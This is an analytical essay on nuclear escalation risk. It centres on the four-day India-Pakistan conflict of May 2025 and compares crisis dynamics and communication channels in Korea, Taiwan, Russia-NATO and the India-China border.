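In November 2008 ten gunmen from Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistani militant group, killed 166 people in Mumbai. Indian ministers considered air strikes but decided against them. During the attack, a man pretending to be India's foreign minister phoned Pakistan's president and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on alert before American officials helped establish that the call was a hoax. India hoped that restraint and evidence would persuade Pakistan to punish the organisers, but Pakistan did little. Some of the former Indian officials whom McClafferty interviewed said this was why India no longer trusts joint investigations.

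India showed restraint in 2008 but changed its approach in 2016. After gunmen killed 19 Indian soldiers at Uri, in Kashmir, it sent commandos across the Line of Control and announced the raid. Pakistan denied that any raid had taken place, which spared it from having to retaliate and may have persuaded India that open retaliation carried little risk.

In February 2019, after the Pulwama bombing, Indian aircraft struck what India called a militant training camp near Balakot, outside Kashmir. The next day Pakistan sent its own aircraft, shot down an Indian fighter and captured the pilot. Indian air defences also mistakenly destroyed an Indian helicopter, killing the six men on board and a civilian on the ground. India reportedly threatened to fire missiles and Pakistan promised to fire more in return, but tension fell once Pakistan released the pilot. Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state,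 later wrote that his Indian counterpart had told him Pakistan was preparing nuclear weapons and India was getting ready to do the same. Neither government has confirmed this.

### The four days of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in a meadow near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. Survivors said the gunmen had picked out Hindu men. The Resistance Front, an offshoot of Lashkar-e-Taiba, claimed the attack and later withdrew the claim. India published little evidence of a link to Pakistan, but most outside governments accepted that there was one because of Pakistan's long record of supporting such groups. Pakistan called the attack a false flag operation by India and offered to take part in a neutral inquiry, which India refused. On 23 April India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which had divided the rivers of the Indus basin between the two countries since 1960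 and survived every earlier crisis. Pakistan replied that it would treat any diversion of the water as an act of war.

Shortly after one in the morning on 7 May, India launched Operation Sindoor, striking nine sites that it linked to militants. Seven were in or near Kashmir. The other two, Muridke and Bahawalpur, were in the Pakistani heartland of Punjab, where India had not struck so deeply since the 1971 war. India used cruise missiles against Pakistan for the first time but hit no military targets. India says it told Pakistan over a military hotline that it would stop there if Pakistan did.

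India may have lost aircraft because of this restraint. Air forces usually attack enemy radars and anti-aircraft missiles first, but that would have killed Pakistani soldiers. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian jets. In the Stimson Center paper, Clary finds evidence for up to four, including a Rafale and a Mirage 2000 that reporters identified from wreckage in India. Pakistan flies neither type. At the end of May General Anil Chauhan, then India's chief of defence staff, admitted that India had lost aircraft but rejected the figure of six. India later claimed to have shot down several Pakistani planes, which Pakistan denies.

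Clary thinks the conflict could have ended that day, with India having punished the militants and Pakistan having punished the Indian air force. Pakistan's leaders apparently decided that this would not deter another attack. On the next two nights Indian gunners fired at waves of drones over western and northern India. On the morning of 8 May India sent its own drones against Pakistani air-defence radars, including one at Lahore, and called this a reply "in the same domain, with the same intensity".

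But Pakistan denied launching any drones, so many Pakistanis saw what India considered a proportionate reply as a second unprovoked attack. Pakistan's military spokesman said that India had "lost the plot". Even Pakistanis who believed India's account could object that India had answered raids on fairly small cities by attacking Karachi and Lahore, the two largest in Pakistan. Pakistan may have denied the launches to look restrained, but the denial hid from its public the act that India was answering. The choice of targets also carried the kind of risk that Posen described, because every radar that India destroyed made a bigger air attack easier, whatever India intended.

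Meanwhile the two armies shelled each other across the Line of Control. More than 50 people died there, perhaps most of those killed in the conflict. Neither army tried to hold new ground.

On the night of 9 to 10 May both sides attacked air bases, and it is still unclear who did so first. Soon after midnight, Indian time, Indian defences apparently intercepted a Pakistani ballistic missile near Sirsa, about 130 kilometres inside India. Indian officials say that high-speed missiles were attacking their bases from 1.40, while McClafferty's chronology gives 1.40 as the time India's own strikes began. At about 2.15 Pakistan's military spokesman said that India had fired six missiles that landed in India, but no evidence for this has appeared. Clary suggests that Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for using ballistic missiles, or may have misread signs of the coming Indian attack. If Pakistan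 did fire because it expected an Indian attack, the last night of fighting began with something close to pre-emption.

Around 3 a.m., Indian missiles hit Nur Khan, waking people in Islamabad. India says it struck eleven sites that night, seven of them air bases. Satellite images confirm damage at most of the bases, though not enough to put them out of action. Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India for the first time, along with larger drones than it had used before.

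The two governments still disagree about much of this. Clary's paper appeared less than three weeks after the ceasefire, so its assessments are provisional.

| Disputed point | India's account | Pakistan's account | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the strikes of 7 May | More than 100 terrorists | 40 civilians | Many militants are unlikely to have been there, since Pakistan had been clearing likely targets |
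| Drones over India on 7–9 May | Pakistan sent several hundred | Pakistan sent none until the last night | Favours India, whose air defences were plainly firing at something |
| Damage to Indian bases on 10 May | Limited, at four sites | Major, at 15 air bases | Images show little or no damage |
| Origin of the ceasefire | Pakistan asked for it directly | American diplomacy brought it about | Washington passed messages, and Pakistani officers also rang their Indian counterparts |

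### How near was nuclear use in 2025?

On 8 May Vice President JD Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". The next day he rang Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, to warn of a high probability of dramatic escalation, after the administration received what CNN's sources called "alarming intelligence". He called at 9.30 pm Indian time, more than five hours before the strike on Nur Khan, so the strike cannot have caused the initial alarm, contrary to some newspaper accounts.

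Nobody has published the intelligence. Clary thinks the Americans may have seen Pakistan preparing ballistic missiles, but doubts that conventional preparations alone would have changed their minds so quickly. The intelligence may also have been about a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear forces. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Americans were concerned about an Indian launch of a BrahMos missile.

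At 8 a.m. Indian time on 10 May, Reuters reported that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Three hours later the defence minister said no meeting had been scheduled. According to Clary, open nuclear signalling was more limited than in many earlier crises.

Several safeguards seem to have remained in place in May 2025, as they did during Petrov's false alarm. Pakistan's Command Authority apparently never met, and there is no public evidence that either side moved warheads. A rumour that India hit a nuclear store in Pakistan's Kirana Hills rests on unreliable videos, one of them from a different conflict, and the Indian air force denies hitting the site. The offices of Pakistan's nuclear planning staff are more than a kilometre from the Nur Khan base.

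These safeguards may be getting weaker. Musharraf said in 2017 that neither country kept warheads on its missiles during the 2002 crisis, so preparing a launch would have taken a day or two. In Geo News' *War is not an option* (2026), Munir Akram, a former Pakistani ambassador to the United Nations, writes that India has since put nuclear weapons in canisters, which makes them quicker to fire, and fitted warheads to missiles on its submarines. Akram is partisan, but if he is right, India could now launch part of its force without that delay.

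The danger was probably greatest in the hours after the strikes of 10 May. Indian media reported intercepted messages suggesting that Pakistan feared its command system would be attacked next. If so, Pakistan's leaders had begun to consider that a strike such as the one on Nur Khan might be a step towards disabling that system. Such strikes are dangerous because they can be interpreted this way, but there is no evidence that Pakistan's leaders considered using nuclear weapons in response.

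### What Indian and Pakistani experts told BASIC

McClafferty's study, published in March 2026 by BASIC, a British think tank, is the fullest account of how Indians and Pakistanis understood the crisis. It draws on 30 online interviews with experts and former diplomats and military personnel from the two countries, which McClafferty compared with speeches, official statements and press reports.

Indians and Pakistanis disagreed even about when the crisis began. Indians dated it to 22 April, when an act of terrorism took place that they blamed on the Pakistani state, so they saw the strikes of 7 May as a response. Pakistanis dated it to 7 May, when India attacked across an international border. Each side could therefore believe it was only responding. McClafferty explains this with two ideas from political psychology. People tend to see their own side as peaceful and defensive, and they assume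 that a long-standing enemy acts in bad faith, so they read even its cautious acts as hostile. For example, Pakistanis described their country's offer of a joint inquiry as openness, while some former Indian officials saw it as a ploy to distract from Pakistan's responsibility.

McClafferty concludes that escalation was mainly deliberate. India knew that it was crossing a geographical threshold on 7 May, and Pakistan's missile and drone attack on Indian bases, Operation Bunyanum Marsoos, was just as intentional. India also avoided army movements that threatened an invasion, which it knew to be one of Pakistan's nuclear red lines. Clary, working without the interviews, similarly thinks that each side was sometimes surprised by the other's moves but that neither went several steps further than it intended.

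The crisis still carried risks of accidental and inadvertent escalation. Eleven interviewees worried that a technical mishap could make such a fast-moving crisis spiral out of control. One such mishap had already happened in 2022, when a missile went astray. Fake videos and recordings also circulated, including some of Indian officials apologising to Pakistan and of Pakistani leaders admitting defeat.

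These interviews are better evidence of what experts in the two countries believe than of what the countries' leaders thought in May 2025. Former officials may also prefer to remember their own side as in control. One former Indian officer was confident that the strike on Nur Khan would not lead to nuclear war because such a war would hurt both sides equally badly. That is a reason for Pakistan not to start a nuclear war on purpose, but India could not have inferred from it how Pakistan was interpreting the explosions.

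McClafferty classifies the crisis as "stability-instability" in Bell and Macdonald's scheme, with some signs of movement towards brinkmanship. Many Pakistani experts reject this label because it implies that nuclear weapons leave room for conventional fighting, whereas Pakistan's declared policy is to make India fear that a conventional attack could lead to nuclear war.

### What stopped the fighting

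On the morning of 10 May the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, phoned Pakistan's army chief, General Asim Munir, and offered American help in starting talks. The offer had some value for Pakistan, because India has insisted since 1972 that the two countries settle their disputes without outsiders. Pakistan seems to have agreed to a ceasefire in that call or soon afterwards, probably before it could know how much damage its missiles had done. Rubio then spoke to India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, who reportedly replied that any proposal had to come through military channels.

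The two armies' directors general of military operations share a hotline. In several earlier crises the two sides stopped using it because each feared that the other would use it to deceive. On 10 May the Pakistani director rang at 9.15 a.m. Indian time, and his Indian counterpart did not answer. India says he was in meetings, but Clary suspects that the government was still deciding what he should say. The two men spoke briefly at 1.15 p.m., and at 3.30 p.m. they agreed to stop fighting at 5 p.m.

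The hotline worked only once political leaders wanted a ceasefire, as 13 of McClafferty's interviewees noted. Before that, Pakistan had waited four hours for the Indian director on the morning after the heaviest strikes of the conflict. An Indian journalist close to the government reported a short exchange at 10.38 about Pakistani fears that India was about to attack the port of Karachi, but India's official timeline omits it.

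Older agreements also helped a little. Since 1988 the two countries have promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and three interviewees said that this had kept nuclear sites off the target lists. But the agreement does not cover air bases, and some of those that India hit are at or near places where Pakistan keeps aircraft or missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. Another agreement, prompted by earlier crises, requires the countries to notify each other of large military exercises, and a third requires notice of ballistic missile tests. The missile test agreement leaves out cruise missiles such as the BrahMos, and neither notification agreement was written for a conflict already under way.

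Both governments could also tell their publics that they had won. India said it had punished terrorists and forced Pakistan to back down. Pakistan pointed to the Indian jets it had shot down and said its deterrent had held. These claims made it easier to stop, as similar claims had in 2019, but McClafferty found no evidence that they decided the outcome. Nor do they explain why both governments wanted to stop on 10 May. Clary attributes this to a combination of military pressure and American persuasion, perhaps helped by a feeling in Pakistan that it had hit back and made its point. India had less obvious reason to stop if its strikes had gone as well as it said. It apparently judged that further gains were not worth the losses and danger.

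### Does relying on mediators invite more risk?

Outsiders, mainly Americans, have helped to calm most of these crises, and both governments have reason to expect them to do so again. This could make each government bolder, as an adapted version of the earlier brinkmanship formula shows. Suppose that a government is willing to run a 1% risk of disaster and believes that Washington will mediate successfully four times out of five. It will accept a confrontation that would carry a 5% risk without mediation, because it expects mediation to cut that risk to 1%. If Washington actually succeeds only half the time, the remaining risk is 2.5%, two and a half times what the government meant to accept. Even if the government is right about Washington, it may end up running the same 1% risk as it would have without a mediator, but in a more violent crisis.

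The prospect of mediation may also give a state a reason to look dangerous. Clary notes that in some past crises Pakistan seems to have changed the readiness of its nuclear forces mainly for the Americans to see. In May 2025 the report of a Command Authority meeting came out half an hour before Washington published its account of Rubio's call to Munir. The order of events is too uncertain to show that one caused the other, but the report would have been a very effective way to get American attention, though a risky one because India could see it too.

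On the other hand, mediators do not always reward the side that took the risk. In 1999 Pakistan hoped that fighting in Kargil would bring outside pressure on India over Kashmir, but Clinton told Sharif to withdraw. A government that remembers this has less reason to start a crisis in the hope of outside help. There is also no good way to know how India and Pakistan would behave if they expected no help. They might be more careful, or they might fight longer than they did in 2025.

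The clearer problem is that American help is unreliable. Within a day the United States went from calling the conflict none of its business to urgent telephone diplomacy. Its role in the ceasefire also caused a dispute. President Trump announced the ceasefire about half an hour before India did, and Rubio added that the two sides would hold talks on a broad set of issues at a neutral site. India denied agreeing to either the agenda or the site, and rejected Trump's claim that he had used trade as an inducement. Pakistan thanked Washington, and eight interviewees said that the crisis had restored Pakistan's trust in the United States as a go-between. But India insists that the ceasefire was a bilateral matter and may be less willing to accept American help in another crisis.

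### What each government learned

In a speech on 12 May 2025, Modi described a "new normal" in which India would answer any terrorist attack on its own terms, would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail", and would no longer distinguish between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them. Indian analysts concluded from the operation that India could carry out some conventional strikes without crossing Pakistan's nuclear threshold.

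Pakistan drew almost the opposite conclusion. Its foreign ministry said the country's counterstrikes had restored the credibility of its deterrent, and rejected the idea of a new normal. Akram says Pakistan was following a policy of "quid pro quo plus", answering each Indian attack one step higher. By his account, India realised that Pakistan would keep doing this and asked the United States for a ceasefire. This account is hard to reconcile with Pakistan's repeated calls to the Indian military on 10 May.

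The lessons India and Pakistan drew from the 2025 crisis encourage both to fight harder next time. India thinks it can strike air bases deep inside Pakistan without provoking a nuclear response, while Pakistan thinks it can make India stop by matching it with conventional missiles. One of McClafferty's interviewees called this mismatch among the most alarming features of the crisis because it encourages both sides to take more risks. Another expected the next confrontation to start where the last one ended, as does Akram, who writes from a strongly Pakistani point of view. If they are right, the next crisis will begin with fewer intermediate steps left before nuclear use. The main thresholds that neither side crossed in 2025 were a ground offensive, an attack on a port and a strike on nuclear forces or their command.

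Domestic politics add to the pressure, because a government that has promised to answer every attack and told voters it won the last round will find it harder to do less next time. Clary expects the toll of the conflict to make both sides somewhat more cautious in the short term, but he also expects future crises to become more severe.

### Since the ceasefire

Changes to armed forces since May 2025 have followed these lessons. Akram writes that Pakistan has built a conventional force of Fatah missiles able to reach all of India's military facilities, visibly separated its nuclear command from it, and put all its forces, conventional and strategic, under one chief of defence forces. Acton's work on entanglement suggests separating commands in this way, which could make it easier for India to tell a conventional launch from a nuclear one. But a larger missile force also gives India more reason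 to strike early and deep in a war. Akram lists ways the nuclear threshold could be crossed, including an accidental attack on nuclear weapons, a mistaken attack on a command post, a conventional missile that looks like a nuclear one and a field commander who fires without orders. He thinks India could not win another war, but most of the dangers he lists could arise even if neither side expected to win.

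India and Pakistan have not exchanged missile strikes again since the May 2025 ceasefire, but there has still been shooting along the border. According to Free Press Journal's *Indian Army Opens Fire After Suspicious Movement Along Rajouri LoC*, Indian troops fired for nearly 90 minutes one Friday night in 2026 at suspicious movement on the Line of Control in Rajouri district and drew fire from the other side. Nobody was hurt. CNA's *India, Pakistan summon top diplomats over border incident* (2026) reports that the two countries summoned each other's top diplomats in early October after Pakistan accused Indian forces of killing two unarmed civilians. India rejected the accusation and said that those involved had crossed the border illegally.

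The language has also become harsher. In September Chauhan, by then retired, warned that Pakistan's new defence pacts might make it overconfident (Rana, *Pak pacts may fuel 'overconfidence'*, 2026). In October Pakistan's foreign ministry accused India's defence minister of threatening military aggression and promised a forceful response to any attack (The Express Tribune, *Pakistan condemns Indian defence minister's remarks threatening military aggression*, 2026). According to Akram, India describes Operation Sindoor as paused and has said it will attack in response to any terrorist incident.

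In December it was Pakistan that accused India. Attackers took 23 hostages at Reko Diq, a mining project in the Pakistani province of Balochistan, and killed four of them before Pakistani special forces rescued the rest. *RAW directly involved in planning Reko Diq attack, says Naqvi* (Naqvi, 2026) reports that Pakistan's interior minister, who shares the reporter's surname, said India's foreign intelligence agency had been directly involved in the planning. India called the charge baseless and told Pakistan to attend to its internal problems (Acharya, 2026, in Hindi). If Pakistan adopted the rule that Modi announced in 2025, it would have to strike India after making this accusation.

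## How does the danger differ in Korea, around Taiwan and between Russia and NATO?

If both governments wanted to stop fighting, North and South Korean officers could not telephone each other today the way Indian and Pakistani officers could in May 2025. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said in June 2026 that no channel between the two Koreas still worked, including the emergency hotlines, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea says all communication channels with DPRK cut off* (2026).

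Korea, Taiwan and the border between Russia and NATO also differ from South Asia because the United States has allies or partners in all three places, so a local clash could draw in a country with one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. Acton thinks that politics is the main thing that brings nuclear-armed states to the edge of war, and that doctrine and technology matter more once they are fighting.

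### Korea: both sides plan to strike first

Seoul lies about 50 kilometres from the border, within range of North Korean artillery, and about 195 kilometres from Pyongyang. A ballistic missile on its lowest-energy path would cover those 195 kilometres in about 200 seconds. This estimate uses the formula √(2*R*/*g*), which gives the rough flight time in seconds over a short distance *R* in metres, where *g* is gravitational acceleration (9.8 m/s²). In that time somebody would have to detect the launch, report it and decide what to do, which helps explain why both governments plan to act before the other's missiles leave the ground.

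South Korea has no nuclear weapons. It relies on its alliance with the United States and on accurate conventional missiles. It would use the missiles to destroy North Korean launchers before they fired, a plan called Kill Chain, and to attack North Korea's leaders in retaliation. Bowers and Hiim (2021), in *Conventional Counterforce Dilemmas*, explain the strategy as a way of coping with both a nuclear North Korea and the possibility that the United States will abandon the South. They think it faces serious technical problems and makes a crisis less stable. Former South Korean officers replied in War on the Rocks that these forces are essential to stability. The officers have a good case in peacetime, because the forces let Seoul answer small attacks without depending on American nuclear weapons. The danger would come in a crisis, when North Korea would have to guess whether the South was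 about to use its missiles. In October 2023 the South Korean defence minister described his policy as punishing any provocation immediately, strongly and "until the end". CSIS's *South Korea's Offensive Military Strategy and Its Dilemma* questions whether Pyongyang understands that the aim is defensive.

In September 2022 North Korea passed a new law on nuclear weapons. Its leader, Kim Jong Un, cited Kill Chain as a sign that the situation was getting worse, according to Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*. The 2013 law had allowed nuclear use to repel an attack by a hostile nuclear state. DW reported that the new law also allows a pre-emptive strike if North Korea detects an imminent attack on its leadership, even a non-nuclear one. APLN's *North Korea’s Nuclear Use Doctrine* points to another condition, "taking initiative in war", under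 which North Korea could use nuclear weapons to gain the upper hand in a war rather than to end it.

Under the best-known clause, if an attack endangers Kim's command, a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* interprets this as an attempt to deter the kind of strike on the leadership that American and South Korean forces have rehearsed. IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?* reports that North Korea revised the rule in March 2026, but the wording it quotes is almost the same as in 2022.

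The clause makes sense as a deterrent, because killing Kim would no longer stop a nuclear attack. But officers would have to judge whether losing contact with Pyongyang meant that an attack on the leadership had begun, or only that a bomb had cut a cable.

38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) describes North Korea's nuclear command as a balancing act, since Kim Jong Un keeps sole authority over the weapons while he is alive and in contact. If he delegated that authority to commanders during a crisis, they could still launch if he were killed or cut off, but a mistaken launch would become more likely.

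The two countries' plans are dangerous together because South Korea would watch for launchers leaving their shelters before carrying out Kill Chain, and North Korea would move its launchers out if it feared Kill Chain. *Lousy Deterrence Options on the Korean Peninsula* (Bowers and Hiim, 2024) reports that North Korea delivered 250 nuclear-capable launchers to front-line units in August 2024. If South Korea and the United States destroyed nine in ten of them, 25 would be left. North Korea probably has only fifty or sixty warheads, so most of these launchers would have to carry conventional missiles, and the South could not easily tell which ones did.

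The most likely trigger in Korea is a small clash on the Military Demarcation Line, in the demilitarised zone between North and South. North Korea has been fortifying its side since April 2024, and its soldiers sometimes cross the line while working. South Korean troops broadcast a warning, then fire warning shots if the soldiers cross. Xinhua's *S. Korean military fires warning shots* (2026) reports 17 crossings in 2025 and describes one in August 2026 that ended when the soldiers withdrew.

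On 21 September 2026 a mine explosion in the demilitarized zone (DMZ) injured three South Korean soldiers, two of them seriously. South Korea and the UN Command, the American-led force that oversees the armistice, concluded that North Korea had deliberately planted mines south of the demarcation line. North Korea called the findings fabricated, according to The Korea Herald's *UN chief calls for restoration of inter-Korean communication channels amid DMZ tensions* (2026).

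North Korea then lowered its stated threshold for retaliation several times within a month. *Seoul dismisses Pyongyang's criticism of border warning shots as 'groundless'* (Bahk, 2026) cites the South Korean researcher Hong Min, who traced the change. In late September North Korea threatened to respond to direct fire or to rounds landing on its side. It later warned against crossing the line by even a millimetre, and by 19 October it was describing warning shots themselves as a threat to its soldiers. Kim Yo-jong, the leader's sister, counted 201 such shots, close to South Korea's own figure. *Kim Jong Un's sister issues new warning to South Korea* (CNA, 2026) reports that she also threatened to "mercilessly eliminate" South Korean forces if their warning fire did any harm.

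South Korean troops following the same procedure as in August could therefore cross a threshold that did not exist then. Hong thinks this makes a clash more likely. He also thinks North Korea mainly wanted the South to hold its fire until the fortifications were finished, so the new threshold may be partly a bluff, but a South Korean sergeant has no way to find out whether it is.

A similar crisis in August 2015 ended well. North Korean mines maimed two South Korean soldiers, the South resumed propaganda broadcasts by loudspeaker, and the two armies exchanged fire. Senior officials then met for several days at the border village of Panmunjom, where North Korea expressed regret and the South agreed to switch off its loudspeakers. In 2026 South Korea again proposed military talks, about where the border line runs (Park, 2026, *Seoul again proposes talks with North Korea on border lines*). The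 UN Command reached the North Korean army to arrange talks, but the effort stalled after Seoul publicly demanded an apology, Jeongmin Kim (2026) writes in *Seoul’s demand for mine apology derailed push for North Korea talks*.

### Taiwan: confidence that a war would stay conventional

China claims Taiwan, which governs itself, and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but does not promise to fight for it. A 2005 Chinese law allows the government to use "non-peaceful means" if it decides that the chances of peaceful unification are exhausted. Other countries cannot know exactly when Beijing would decide this, and Beijing itself may not know in advance.

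A war over Taiwan would most probably begin deliberately, with a blockade or an invasion. The most likely accidental trigger is a collision or a stray shot during one of China's exercises, which have come closer to the island. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei, China fired ballistic missiles into the seas around Taiwan, some of them over the island. In a live-fire exercise at the end of December 2025, Chinese rockets landed within 24 nautical miles of Taiwan's coast, according to Taiwanese officials.

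Beijing broke off official contact with Taipei in 2016. American and Chinese forces have channels for talking, but China tends to withdraw them when it is angry. It suspended several after Pelosi's visit, and its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two presidents agreed to restore military contacts that November. Some Chinese officials have compared these channels to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed, because they let American ships and aircraft operate near China with less fear of the consequences. This is Schelling's reasoning about shared risk, and it gives China a motive to keep the channels unreliable.

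If a war did start, American forces would have strong military reasons to attack the missiles that China could use against ships and air bases. One of these, the DF-26, can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Suppose that one launcher in five had a nuclear warhead and that American analysts could not tell which. If American forces destroyed ten launchers, the chance of hitting at least one nuclear launcher would be 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The one-in-five figure is invented, but even if only one launcher in twenty were nuclear, the chance would be about 40%.

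In *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017), the American political scientist Caitlin Talmadge concluded that such a campaign would pose a large but not total threat to China's nuclear arsenal, and that Chinese nuclear escalation was a significant risk. She thought the physical damage would matter less than what Chinese leaders inferred from it about American aims. They might accept the loss of a few nuclear missiles as a by-product of a limited war, but with the United States already bombing the Chinese mainland, they would have less reason to believe that its aims were limited.

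For *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel read Chinese-language sources and interviewed members of China's strategic community. They found that Chinese strategists were confident a conventional war with the United States would not turn nuclear, but doubted that anyone could control a nuclear war once it had begun. China's forces fitted these views at the time, with plans only for nuclear retaliation and no battlefield nuclear weapons.

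Cunningham and Fravel think this confidence could be dangerous. A government that believes the nuclear threshold is far off has little reason to look for acts that might cross it. It might, for example, attack American early-warning satellites without realising how the United States could interpret that. American strategists worry more than Chinese strategists that a conventional war could turn nuclear, but are more hopeful that a nuclear war could be limited. An American president might therefore use a few nuclear weapons, expecting China to respond in kind and then stop, while Chinese leaders believed that no such limit could hold.

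These findings are compatible with Talmadge's, because she asks how Chinese leaders would react under bombardment, while Cunningham and Fravel report what strategists say in peacetime. If the strategists' confidence is sincere, it makes China less likely to plan on using nuclear weapons first and less likely to avoid a war in which it might feel driven to use them. But these strategists would not be making the decision, and China's forces have changed since 2019. The US Defense Department put China's stockpile of warheads in the low 200s in 2020 and above 600 by 2024. A larger arsenal is harder to destroy, which weakens Talmadge's mechanism. It also gives China more options for limited nuclear use, so its strategists may now be less sceptical of such use.

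The Korean and Taiwanese confrontations also affect each other. The United States built its missile defences at home with North Korea in mind, but Acton notes that they make China and Russia worry about whether their own nuclear forces could retaliate. He calls this kind of problem a "trilemma", because a measure aimed at one rival alarms another. If a crisis in Korea led the United States to send more missile defences to the region, China could see them as a threat.

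### Russia and NATO: threats and the steps that followed

Four NATO members border Ukraine, and allied governments have armed it since Russia invaded in February 2022. The most likely trigger for a direct clash is a Russian drone, missile or aircraft in the wrong place. The missile that landed in Poland in 2022 briefly seemed to be such a case. On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025 about twenty Russian drones entered Poland. Polish and Dutch fighters shot down several, the first time in the war that allied aircraft had fired on Russian drones over NATO territory. One house was damaged, probably by a missile that a Polish fighter had fired at a drone. Russia denied aiming at Poland, and allied governments disagreed about whether the drones had strayed. Estonia said that on 19 September three Russian fighters spent about twelve minutes in its airspace, which Russia denied.

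A more dangerous incident, on 29 September 2022, drew less attention. A Russian fighter released a missile near a British surveillance aircraft carrying a large crew over the Black Sea. Russia blamed a technical fault, and the British government publicly accepted that explanation. A year later the BBC reported, citing Western defence sources, that the pilot had mistaken an ambiguous message from his ground controller for permission to fire, and that his missile had missed. If the report is right, a misunderstanding could have killed the crew of a NATO aircraft in the week that Russia announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions.

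A shooting does not always lead to war, though. In November 2015 Turkey, a NATO member, shot down a Russian bomber that Turkey said had spent 17 seconds in its airspace. A Russian pilot died, and Russia responded with sanctions. But Russia and Turkey were not then on opposite sides of a large war on Russia's border.

Russia has repeatedly threatened escalation to discourage Western help for Ukraine, and some of its warnings have not had the effect it wanted.

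| Russian threat | What happened next |
|---|---|
| February 2022: President Putin warned outsiders against interfering and put nuclear forces on a special alert | Allied governments sent Ukraine artillery rockets, air defences and, in 2023, tanks |
| September 2022: Putin promised to defend Russian territory, including land about to be annexed, with all available means, and said he was not bluffing | Ukraine went on attacking there and retook the city of Kherson in November |
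| September 2024: Putin said that Western missiles fired deep into Russia would put NATO at war with it | The United States allowed such strikes in November; Russia loosened its stated conditions for nuclear use and fired a new missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro |

Some observers conclude that Russia's nuclear threats were bluffs, and that Western governments lost time and Ukrainian lives by taking them seriously. Others answer that nothing terrible happened because those governments were careful. They sent no troops to fight, refused to enforce a no-fly zone, and waited more than two years before letting Ukraine fire American long-range missiles into Russia. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2024 that there had been a genuine risk of Russian nuclear use in autumn 2022, though he also thought the West should not be unnecessarily intimidated.

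The lack of a nuclear response so far does not settle whether Russia's threats were bluffs. Suppose that Western governments took ten steps that Russia had warned against. If every threat was empty, the chance of no nuclear response was 100%. If each step carried a 5% risk, the chance was still about 60%. Someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely would now put the chance of bluff at about 63%. If caution had reduced the risk to 1% a step, the chance of no nuclear response would have been about 90%. What Russian leaders said in private would be better evidence, and the little that is public points to real danger in the autumn of 2022 and much less at other times.

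The warnings of autumn 2026 concern Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic Sea that borders Poland and Lithuania. In late September several Russian embassies said that NATO was preparing an air and naval blockade, and that Russia would be ready to use "all its arsenal, including nuclear weapons", to prevent the region's isolation, according to ABC News' *Russia warns NATO of a possible nuclear response* (2026). Russia also sent NATO a written message. NATO replied that none of its activities threatened Russia, and it had more Baltic exercises planned for October. One of the embassies added that Russia had "no plans to escalate tensions with Europe", as Meduza's *Russia threatens NATO with a nuclear strike* (2026) reports.

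If NATO never intended a blockade, we can't tell from the absence of one whether the threat worked. An earlier dispute is more useful evidence. In June 2022 Lithuania stopped Russian trains from carrying sanctioned goods to Kaliningrad. Russia threatened serious consequences, and in July the European Commission advised that the trains could run. The Commission's advice looks more like caution than calling a bluff, though the threat was not explicitly nuclear and the goods had little military importance.

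The problem Posen described could also arise in Europe, over Kaliningrad. Russia keeps Iskander missiles there, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and Western officers have said that the main military sites there would be among the first targets if Russia attacked an ally. NATO would want to destroy the radars and launchers to protect its troops. Russia might see this as an attack on its nuclear forces and its territory, the two things it has most explicitly threatened to defend with nuclear weapons.

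The likelihood of such a war is disputed. Danish intelligence officials have warned that Russia could attack a NATO country within months. Crowley (2026), in *Are Europe and Russia Slow-Walking to World War III?*, finds it absurd to think the Kremlin would provoke NATO simply to test it. Crowley also calls Putin's recent talk of using "all the weapons at our disposal" the most explicit nuclear language from a superpower in over forty years, but that is hard to reconcile with Putin's very similar words in September 2022. The point about motive is stronger, since Russia's armed forces have not openly attacked NATO's supply routes inside Poland. The Polish government did, however, blame Russian intelligence for an explosion in November 2025 that damaged a railway used to supply Ukraine.

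Russia and NATO have better channels for contact than the two sides in Korea. The American and Russian armed forces opened a direct line in March 2022, and their defence ministers spoke the day after a Russian fighter collided with an American drone over the Black Sea in March 2023. In November 2024 Russia used the two countries' nuclear risk-reduction centres to give Washington brief notice before firing a missile at Dnipro. The notice probably prevented a few minutes of serious alarm, because American satellites would have detected the launch and the missile could have carried nuclear warheads.

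### How India and China fought without guns

Indian and Chinese soldiers fought with stones, clubs and their hands in the Galwan valley, high in the Himalayas, on the night of 15 June 2020. India lost 20 men, and China later acknowledged four deaths. A 1996 agreement bars both sides from opening fire within two kilometres of the line that separates them. India's foreign minister said afterwards that his country's soldiers had carried firearms and kept to the rule.

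The rule did not prevent deaths, but it gave both governments an agreed threshold that was easy to recognise, and each could see that the other had not crossed it. In Korea, by contrast, gunfire is part of the normal procedure for turning soldiers back, so a shot does not clearly show that a limit has been crossed. North Korea has also been changing its threshold by announcement.

The restraint began to weaken almost immediately. India gave its commanders more freedom to use firearms, and in September 2020 soldiers fired shots on the border for the first time in 45 years. Nobody was hit, and each side blamed the other. Commanders and diplomats met many times over the next four years before India and China agreed in October 2024 on how to resume patrols. They could take that long because the fighting was in remote mountains and did not threaten either country's leaders or nuclear forces.

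Korea differs from the other two cases because the leader in one of the capitals within a few minutes' missile range controls nuclear weapons and fears that the other side would try to kill him. Short distances alone do not set Korea apart, since the formula used for Korea gives a ballistic missile flight time of about three minutes across the Taiwan Strait and four from Kaliningrad to Warsaw.

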